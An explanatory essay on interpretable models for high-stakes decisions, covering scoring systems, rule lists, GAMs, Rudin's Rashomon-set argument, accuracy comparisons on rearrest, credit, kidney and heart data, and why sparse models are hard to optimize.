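# Limits on designing interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

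## What is an interpretable model, and why is it wanted for high-stakes decisions?

An interpretable model is a predictive model constrained so that people can follow how it computes its output. Demand for such models comes mostly from medicine, criminal justice and credit, where a prediction can help decide who gets a hospital bed, bail or a mortgage. Many models now used in these fields are impossible for outsiders to follow.

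A model is a formula or procedure that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction. Features might include age, blood pressure, or number of earlier arrests. A learning algorithm searches for the model with the smallest training loss, a number that measures the model's errors on past cases with known outcomes. One simple loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong. When a model returns a risk instead of a yes or no, researchers often grade it by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

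In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks are, or if a company keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it well enough if its owner published it.

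The usual remedy for a black box is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards. SHAP divides the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each feature. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a 15% risk against an average of 10%, where the gap might break down into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication. LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's behavior near a single case. A saliency map marks the pixels to which an image model's output is most sensitive. Rudin objects to all such methods because the explanation may not match what the black box computes.

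### Models that fit on an index card

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Several types of model can be this small.

A decision tree has a question at each fork (is the patient over 70?), and the answer determines which branch the case follows until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a tree with one long branch. The user tries if-then rules in order and stops at the first that fits. Rudin gives an example that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years. It has only three rules. The first predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, the second for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and the third for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The model predicts no arrest for everyone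 else.

A scoring system adds up a few small whole-number points. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one for sleep apnea. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40, and subtracts 6 for women. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive and may need a test.

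Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients on a ward may get much worse overnight. The score below is invented as an illustration and has no clinical standing.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| More than 24 breaths per minute | 3 |
| Upper blood pressure reading below 100 | 3 |
| Arrived through the emergency department | 1 |
| **Call a doctor if the total is** | **5 or more** |

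A woman of 81 is taking 26 breaths a minute, has an upper blood pressure reading of 112, and came in through the emergency department. Her total is 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 6, so the nurse calls. If her breathing slowed to 20, the total would drop to 3 and the call would be unnecessary. If a clerk had typed her age as 18, the total would be 4 and no call would go out. But the nurse adding up the points could hardly miss that the age was wrong.

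A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of dying; β₀ is a starting value; each f is the curve for one feature; and g is a fixed conversion, often from probabilities to log-odds, that lets the terms be added. Anyone can plot each curve to see what that feature does. The ward score is a very crude GAM, whose curve for age stays at 0 until 75 and then jumps to 2. Smoother curves can matter. In Rudin's example, the risk of rearrest should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent.

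A readable model can still be a bad one. Rudin recounts that the parole score the criminologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928 gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant," though a reader can at least see these flaws.

### A definition made of constraints

One-sentence definitions of interpretability differ. The chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's textbook defines it both as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. These are different abilities, since a clerk who has watched a black box for years might predict its answers quite well without knowing what causes them.

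Rudin and colleagues give up on a universal definition. For them an interpretable model is one that obeys a set of constraints, particular to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the search for such a model as one general problem, which in shorter notation is:

$$\text{choose } f \text{ from } \mathcal{F} \text{ to minimize} \quad \frac{L(f, z_1) + \dots + L(f, z_n)}{n} + C \cdot P(f)$$

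$$\text{while } f \text{ meets every requirement in } R$$

𝓕 is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees, and choosing that class already constrains the model. The first term is the average loss L over the n training cases z₁ to zₙ. The interpretability penalty P grows as the model gets harder to follow, and could be the number of leaves in a tree. R is the list of constraints the model must meet even if they make it less accurate, for instance that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises.

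C sets how much the penalty counts relative to error. Suppose the models are trees, the penalty is the number of leaves, and C is 0.01. A tree with 5 leaves that gets 30% of the training cases wrong has a total of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. A tree with 12 leaves that gets 26% wrong has a total of 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, so the smaller tree is better. At this value of C, an extra leaf has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. If C is 0.001 instead, the totals are 0.305 and 0.272, and the bigger tree is better. The user can choose C by preference or by testing several values on data held back from training.

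The constraints on an interpretable model vary by domain. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) consider ordinary scoring systems too demanding for bedside use, because adding numbers like +5 and −3 under time pressure can lead to mistakes. They allow only checklists in which every item is worth one point. Their checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis has four items: a fall of at least 15% in a measure of lung function from its five-year best, lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, lung function at or below 30%, and a long course of intravenous antibiotics. A patient with at least two points counts as high risk. A doctor can see at once that anyone at or below 30% also meets the 50% item, and so is at high risk regardless of the other items. Insurers would set different requirements.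 *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes that experts in each industry fix the requirements, and that a model counts as interpretable there only if it meets all of them.

A definition this loose could let people call any model interpretable by choosing convenient constraints. Rudin and colleagues reply that performance is no different, since there are dozens of accuracy measures and nobody expects a final list. The comparison is limited because researchers can check an accuracy figure against what happened to the patients, but they can find out whether a constraint helped people understand only by asking or testing them.

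### Why a few columns help and a few pixels do not

For tables, the first constraint designers try is sparsity, the use of few features, rules or terms. Rudin justifies it by an old finding in psychology that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. This works for tables because a column such as "age" means the same thing in every row, so a model that uses five columns gives its user five things to think about.

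A pixel has no fixed meaning. The one in row 40, column 112 may show a bird's eye in one photograph and a twig in the next. A classifier that used only five pixels would be tiny, but nobody could tell from its size why it worked. Rudin and colleagues call images, sound files and text "raw" data and want other constraints for models that use them. For example, an image network might have to reach its decision by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training pictures.

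Even with tabular data, a smaller model is not always clearer, since people tend to distrust a very simple account of something they know to be complicated. For loan decisions, Rudin and colleagues suggest combining several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default, into a larger model.

### What exactly does a person understand?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that papers use the word "interpretable" as if it had an agreed technical meaning, and he separates three things that a person might understand about a model.

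Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole model in a reasonable time, as the nurse did with the ward score. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. A GAM with forty curves is too much to work through by hand, but a person can still understand each curve. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best answer, but nobody could guarantee this for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

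A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A full decision tree with ten levels of questions has 1,024 leaves, but each prediction uses only ten of the questions, so a doctor could follow any single prediction without understanding the whole tree. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even in a decomposable model, a weight that looks self-explanatory may not be. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

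Researchers still apply these labels to whole methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) classify decision trees as simulatable, linear models and GAMs as decomposable, and nearest-neighbor methods, which predict from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent. If Lipton is right, such labels should also specify the size of the model.

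Most of this fits Rudin's scheme. A cap on the number of items makes a model simulatable, and an additive form with meaningful features makes it decomposable. Algorithmic transparency does not fit, because the objective depends only on the finished model f, regardless of how it was produced.

### Which decisions call for one

Rudin uses "high-stakes" for predictions that deeply affect human lives and does not define the term more precisely. European Union lawmakers had to be more specific, so *Annex III* of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, emergency triage and estimates of whether a person will reoffend. According to a recital of the Act, credit scoring is included because a score determines access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications.

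In such settings, a readable model helps people catch mistakes and see what the model leaves out. COMPAS can require more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% for 130 independent entries). COMPAS also does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use it do not know this.

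A model can learn a pattern that is accurate in its data but dangerous to act on. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Interpretable models appeal to doctors largely because doctors can check them against medical knowledge. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) also warns that simple scores may lack accuracy on complex data, though Rudin thinks this loss of accuracy is usually avoidable.

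Rudin and colleagues stress that an interpretable model may well produce distrust. Its merit, in their view, is that it lets users decide whether to trust it.

There is also an argument for secrecy, because people game scores they can read. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, chose logistic regression partly for its interpretability, and Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits, which does not change their ability to repay. Rudin answers that a score open to gaming was badly designed, and that people should have to become better borrowers to raise their scores. That seems right as an ideal, but the features Lipton describes do not meet it.

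Rudin and colleagues see little need for interpretable models in advertising, where the stakes are low, or where a person can check and correct the output afterwards, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. They also exempt cases where the explanation would be trivial ("there is no lesion in this mammogram") and the model is 100% reliable, though few models could meet that condition. They think a self-driving car does need an interpretable model, however reliable it is, because someone will have to find the cause of any crash.

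### Why they are hard to build

Rudin and colleagues give three reasons why an interpretable model can take much more work than a black box. One is that the optimization may be very hard. Training a neural network means adjusting continuous numbers in small steps that lower the loss, but the points in a scoring system are whole numbers, so they can't be adjusted that gradually. A physician who wants a four-item score from 70 yes-or-no variables, with nonzero whole-number points from −10 to 10, has about 147 billion candidates. Billa and colleagues tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones that explicitly optimize for sparsity took significantly longer to train.

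An interpretable model tends to expose faults in the data that an analyst training a black box might never notice, and somebody has to fix them before the model goes into use. Rudin found this when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records dating back to the 1880s. The power engineers could read the team's logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team troubleshoot the data. Rudin and colleagues accept the delay because the resulting model is better.

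The remaining difficulty is that people may not know at the start which constraints to impose. Rudin and colleagues imagine a physician who wants a score for predicting seizures and gets back a model that uses a single feature. The physician realizes only after seeing it that the score should depend heavily on age, and that it should raise false alarms for fewer than 20% of patients without seizures while catching more than 70% of those with them. They advise building many models that meet the known constraints and letting the experts choose. The experts' reasons for their choice then help refine the definition for the next round.

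## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate depends mostly on how predictable the outcome is. When people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes, a small model often does about as well as any other, although some recent studies have found a loss of accuracy. There is much less reason to expect a small model to do as well when the input determines the answer, as it does when software recognizes a chair in a photograph.

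The older view is that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (averages of many decision trees), argued for it in a 2001 essay on two cultures of modeling. Modelers in one culture write down a simple equation for how nature produced the data and draw conclusions from its coefficients. Those in the other want accurate predictions and don't mind if nobody can read the model. Breiman favored the second and accepted that its models would be harder to interpret. Rudin quotes the essay: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and called the conflict the Occam dilemma.

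Rudin thinks the same essay contains the answer to the Occam dilemma. Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four people describe the same crime differently. He saw it as a reason to distrust the first culture, since two statisticians could fit different equations to the same data, find that both passed the usual tests, and reach opposite conclusions about nature. Rudin argues that if there are very many good models, some of them are probably simple.

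### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the best:

$$\text{Rashomon set} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here 𝓕 is the class of models, L̂ is the loss on the training cases, f̂ is the best model in the class and θ is the margin. If the best tree gets 30% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that gets at most 31% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set.

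*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a packing argument to explain why a large Rashomon set, the set of good models, should contain simple ones. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within some fixed distance. If a ball of that radius around a complicated model fits entirely inside the Rashomon set, the simple neighbor is in the set too, so it is also a good model. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

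The argument depends heavily on the supposition about neighbors. Rudin and colleagues find it reasonable for trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and a single deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees exactly. (Boosting, as in the popular XGBoost, builds many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs.) But that single tree may be far too deep for anyone to read, so how closely a readable tree can match the boosted trees has to be tested empirically.

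### From noise to simple models

The packing argument doesn't explain why so many good models exist. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces them to noise in the outcomes, in four steps.

First, noise makes the loss more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and each recorded outcome has a 20% chance of being flipped, the model's error rate on the recorded outcomes rises to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%. With a loss of 0 for each correct prediction and 1 for each wrong one, the variance of the loss is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

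With a more variable loss, training results are a worse guide to results on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the true Rashomon set (the models that are nearly the best on the whole population) satisfies

$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \;\le\; \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

L is the error on the population, n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models in that set, and σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them. The right-hand side depends on the population, so nobody can calculate it in practice, but invented values can illustrate how it changes with the variance. With a million good models, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 training cases, the limit on the gap is about 6.6 percentage points when σ² is 0.09 and 9.2 points when σ² is 0.19.

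In the third step, the analyst notices the gap and simplifies the model. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets. They added noise and used cross-validation to choose the depth of a decision tree, testing each candidate on cases held back from its training. As they added more noise, the chosen trees became shallower, and boosted models ended up with fewer trees.

The last step is that good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complicated one. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 possible trees with a single question and 12,960 with two questions on every path. If one of the single-question trees is good, 1,296 of the larger trees begin with the same question, but only 81 of those are sure to make exactly the same predictions, and most of the others give the wrong answer at some leaf. So the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good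 ones. Semenova and colleagues prove a version of this for trees under conditions they consider typical. They also found that the share of good models fell as complexity increased, on 14 datasets for trees of depth one to seven and on six datasets for linear models. If good models are common in a class, the packing argument suggests that an even simpler class contains some of them.

They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and that most of their results concern a loss that only counts errors. Under some other losses, a single outlier could determine which models are in the set, however noisy the rest of the data.

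The formula's limit also shrinks as the training set grows, because n is in both denominators. With 100,000 training cases instead of 1,000, it drops from 9.2 points to about 0.8. The analyst simplifies because the data are too few to support a more complicated model, so a hospital with 100,000 records has much less reason to give one up, even if its outcomes are just as noisy.

### What a thousand test cases can tell apart

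Noise also makes it hard to find out which model is better. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month, and 20% of the outcomes are irreducible error, the part that no model could get right from the columns the hospital records. A perfect model would then be right 80% of the time. The hospital tests it on 1,000 past patients. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

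$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. A perfect model could therefore easily score anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%, and a model whose true accuracy is 79% will quite often appear to beat it.

Testing both models on the same patients helps, because then only the patients they disagree about affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree about 100 of the 1,000 patients and the black box is right about 55 of those, its accuracy is one percentage point higher. But 100 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

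Many models can fall within this range, so the hospital may as well choose one that its doctors can read. But it has not learned that the models are equally good. With 100,000 test patients, the standard error would be 0.13 points, and a real one-point difference, or 1,000 more correct predictions, would be obvious.

An analyst can check with little effort whether a search for a simple model is likely to succeed. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several standard methods first. If very different methods score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may well be large. On all 52 datasets they tried, allowing more complicated models at first lowered the training error, while the share of good models grew or stayed about the same. After a certain point, more complexity barely reduced the error, and the share began to shrink.

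### Rearrest and credit

The best-known example used to argue that interpretable models need not be less accurate is the three-rule list that CORELS produced from Broward County data. According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors.

This is a strong reason not to pay for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of using a learning algorithm to tune it for accuracy. Rudin also cites broader comparisons that support the argument better. In these, standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well across many crime types and definitions of reoffending. Rudin's work on the New York power grid is also better evidence, since complex methods did no better there than logistic regression.

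In 2018 FICO ran a challenge with Google and several universities on data about people who might default on a loan. The organizers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, apparently because they did not expect an interpretable model to be accurate enough. One team submitted an additive model that people could read from start to finish, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared seven methods on the data, which have 23 features:

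| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Neural network, 8 layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The additive risk model, an interpretable model that combines several small models, was more accurate than the rest. But accuracy varied by about two percentage points across the ten test portions of the data, so the order of the top six models means little. Smaller models also did well. A tree with seven leaves and a GAM that used 11 features each reached about 72% accuracy.

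The models score about the same but use the data differently. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by only 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left that of the additive model unchanged. A rejected applicant might therefore be given quite different reasons depending on the model, and accuracy can't settle which model to use.

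Rudin and colleagues consider this dataset an especially demanding test because it seems to cover only people at high risk of default. But by their own theory, a simple model should most easily match a complex one when outcomes are very noisy, as they probably are here if no model scores much above 73%.

### Secrecy keeps black boxes in use

Simple models do well in courts and banks but haven't taken over, and Rudin blames the business model. A company can charge for each prediction as long as its formula is secret, but customers would have little reason to pay for three short rules they could apply themselves. The company also doesn't bear the consequences of its model's errors, so it loses nothing if a prisoner serves extra years because someone mistyped an entry.

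Secrecy also protects models that fail. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality readings from BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activity while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what went wrong. Rudin admits that the company might never have developed the technology if forced to publish it.

Where the law requires an explanation, a company can provide a post hoc one without disclosing the model. Rudin and colleagues object that the recipient cannot check whether the explanation is complete or even true.

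Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Developers could receive a lump sum for a public model instead of license fees. Rudin concedes that the stricter rule, if applied too broadly, could drive companies away from useful work. It would also face the problem of the thousand test cases, because a regulator would have to decide how large a difference in accuracy still counts as equal. The milder rule avoids that decision and would at least show buyers how much accuracy they gain from the black box.

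### Where the rules cost something

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were never transplanted. The organizations that place kidneys offer each one to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates as refusals add up. They can depart from this order to place a kidney faster, but then they pass over patients with higher priority. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a patient would accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers.

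Their system combines a decision tree with 80 if-then rules drawn from a random forest. They set the penalty for leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence at 1, and the penalty for needlessly removing an easy-to-place one at 0.5. With these penalties, a kidney should stay in the sequence if its chance of early acceptance is at least two thirds. A rule can decide a case only if its entire 99% confidence interval is above or below two thirds. If the tree and the rules contradict each other, or neither gives a certain enough answer, the decision goes to a person or a more complex model.

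Rules decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys, and XGBoost decided the rest. The average cost per kidney was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than the 0.131 when XGBoost decided all of them. Accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone. The whole difference comes from the kidneys that rules decided, because XGBoost decided the rest in both cases. For the kidneys that rules decided, the average cost was about 10% higher than with XGBoost.

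Most of the loss came from the difficult cases. When the tree and the forest rules agreed, as they did for 79.4% of kidneys, the cost was 4.8% higher than XGBoost's. When only one of them was certain, as happened for 14.2% of kidneys, the cost was 20% to 28% higher, and these cases produced about two thirds of the extra cost. Among better-quality kidneys that had been discarded, the system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079, a difference of 159 kidneys, some of which might have gone to a patient.

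Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because with this many test kidneys the standard error of accuracy is below 0.3 percentage points. The outcome is also plainly noisy, since even XGBoost predicts almost one in five cases incorrectly. But the study had more than 100,000 training kidneys, and with that much data a more complicated model can be worth the added complexity.

A better algorithm might have found more accurate rules. The tree came from CART, which Breiman helped to publish in 1984, and Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. Newer algorithms search directly for the best small tree, though they need more computation, and Pollack and colleagues did not try them. The study therefore measured only the accuracy lost by using these particular rules. However, these rules would not fit on an index card, and a smaller set might be less accurate.

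Pollack and colleagues think the loss of accuracy is worth accepting, because doctors can check 113 rules but could not check 21,574 separate decisions. They also point out that the models learned from what surgeons and patients accepted in the past, which is not always what they should have accepted.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) also measured a loss of accuracy with GAMs. It compared several kinds of additive model with XGBoost on 24 public datasets. XGBoost beat the GAM on 12 of the 14 datasets that involved predicting a quantity and on 5 of the 10 that involved predicting a category.

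When an interpretable model is less accurate, the usual cause is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In bicycle rental data, 8 a.m. is busy on working days and quiet on days off. A generalized additive model (GAM) has a single curve for the hour, so it must average the two. Interactions like this break the second assumption of the Rashomon argument, because no sum of single-feature curves comes close to the pattern. In one artificial example where a feature's effect depended on two others, a GAM explained 48% of the variation in the outcome.

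The new model, CALM, draws a separate curve for each situation, such as one for working days and another for days off. It explained 99% in the artificial example. On the real datasets where XGBoost had an advantage over the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap when predicting quantities and 31% when predicting categories. Allowing more conditions per curve raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to take in.

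### Foundation models for tables

XGBoost is no longer the strongest model to compare interpretable models against. Since about 2022, researchers have built tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Such a network reads a new table with its known outcomes and predicts the missing ones in a single pass, without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes these networks as fundamentally opaque.

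Tabular foundation models do very well on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its makers selected from 1,053 to represent real tables. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. *TabArena* (2025) rated a tuned linear model at 919 and XGBoost at 1,446, so XGBoost would be expected to beat the linear model about 95% of the time. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the strongest version of the TabPFN-3 model led every method outside its own family by more than 200 points, which means winning about three times in four. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for that model's successor. In the November leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, TabPFN-3.5 and a newer rival, Kumo-Tabular, win 92% and 95% of their comparisons with other methods.

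In Elo ratings, however, a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Boosted trees already beat GAMs on many public datasets, so the gap in accuracy between GAMs and the best available model has probably grown.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretable and black-box models on a noisy medical problem. The team used a national telephone survey to predict which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. Their explainable boosting machine, an interpretable GAM with some added terms for pairs of features, had an AUC of 0.843. The foundation model TabICL reached 0.844, XGBoost 0.843, and plain logistic regression 0.8405.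 The team had decided before the tests to treat differences under 0.005 as unimportant, and all of these differences are smaller than that. TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, while the GAM took a tenth of a second.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Two of the original features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often result from a heart attack and so reveal the outcome being predicted. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best model and the worst. The dataset is large, so a lack of training cases cannot explain the small gap between models. The survey answers probably contain little that a sum of curves and a few pairs of features would miss.

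Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems." The heart study fits that claim. The TabArena results mix noisy tables with clean ones, so they don't refute it, but they make it risky to assume that a neural network won't improve accuracy on a new table. Rudin and colleagues advise running black boxes first as a baseline, then trying to match them with modern interpretable methods. That baseline should now include a foundation model.

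Foundation models might also become easier to read. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last stage of TabICL with a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases, and the resulting model matched existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could see which past patients determined a prediction and how much each one counted, but couldn't follow how the network computes which patients are similar. Miftachov and colleagues also mention GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM in one pass, so the finished model is as readable as any other GAM.

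### When the input settles the answer

Rudin applies the Rashomon argument only to noisy problems and does not consider computer vision noisy, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin also treats language as not noisy, and concedes that enormous neural networks dominate both fields.

Without noise in the data, the theory gives no reason to expect an accurate simple model. More training data keeps favoring a more complicated model, and the Rashomon set can be tiny. Rudin and colleagues note that such a case is easy to construct by letting a complicated function determine every outcome. A simple model may still exist when the classes lie far apart, as in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, which nearly every method classifies well.

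Tabular data can also be free of noise. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested several models on seven tabular datasets and scored them by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.72. On a dataset where fixed rules turn a car's listed properties into a rating, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost 0.97. A decision tree scored 0.93 on the car data, presumably because it can reproduce rules that a weighted sum can't. Choosing the wrong form of interpretable model can also reduce accuracy on noisy data. On customer churn, which is surely noisy, logistic regression scored 0.60, a decision tree 0.74 and XGBoost 0.75.

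The same reasoning counts against post hoc explanations. A black box always gives the same output for the same input, so a simple model trained to imitate it is fitted to data without noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a conflict between keeping that model simple and making it match the black box accurately, even when a simple model trained on the actual outcomes would predict them as well as the black box does.

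Many medical decisions start from scans or written notes, and some of these decisions depend on noisy outcomes. A scan nearly settles whether a tumor is visible now, but not whether the patient will have one in five years, so the first assumption of the Rashomon argument holds for that prediction. The second still fails, because no short rule about individual pixels comes close to what a good image network computes. Rudin believes that image models can be interpretable without losing accuracy, but the evidence comes from networks that researchers designed for the purpose and tested one at a time.

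## Why is it hard to compute the best small model?

Even if a dataset has an accurate small model, finding it can be very hard. A computer can't find a model with few terms and whole-number points by making small adjustments. It has to search among separate candidates, and each added feature multiplies the number of candidates.

### From a slope to a search

Logistic regression, the standard way to turn a weighted sum of features into a risk, is easy to train. Its loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so small steps downhill lead to the bottom from any starting point.

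A scoring system can use the same loss, but it also has to be short and use whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,(\lambda \cdot x_i)}\right) + C_0\,\|\lambda\|_0$$

$$\text{with every } \lambda_j \text{ a whole number, for example from } -5 \text{ to } 5$$

Here λ is the list of points, xᵢ holds the features of case i, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first term is the logistic loss. In the second term, ‖λ‖₀ is the number of features with nonzero points, and C₀ is the penalty for each one. A feature adds no penalty at zero points and the full penalty at any other value, so the penalty has no slope that can guide the search for the best points.

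If a model has 20 features and each can be assigned a whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21²⁰, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶, candidate models. A computer that checked a billion per second would need almost nine billion years. Limiting the model to five features leaves about 50 billion candidates, which the same computer could check in less than a minute. But with 200 features to choose from, the same limit leaves about 8 × 10¹⁵ candidates, which would take three months.

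The usual objective for a decision tree is to minimize the share of mistakes plus a penalty C for each leaf, as in the earlier comparison of the trees with 5 and 12 leaves. A tree consists of questions, and no series of small steps turns "is the patient over 70?" into "does the patient have diabetes?"

### Where greedy trees fail

CART and similar algorithms avoid the search by being greedy. They pick the question that best separates the outcomes, do the same within each branch, and never go back to change an earlier choice.

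Suppose two drugs each cure a disease but cancel each other out, so that a patient recovers after taking a or b but not both. A hospital has 100 patients, 25 in each group:

| Took a | Took b | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Half of the patients recovered, so a tree with a single leaf is wrong for 50% of them. If C, the penalty per leaf, is 0.01, the tree's total is 0.51. Splitting the patients by drug a leaves the error at 50%, because half of those who took it recovered and so did half of those who did not. The extra leaf raises the total to 0.52. The same is true of drug b, so a greedy algorithm that counts the penalty stops at one leaf. But a tree that splits by both drugs has four leaves and no errors, for a total of 0.04.

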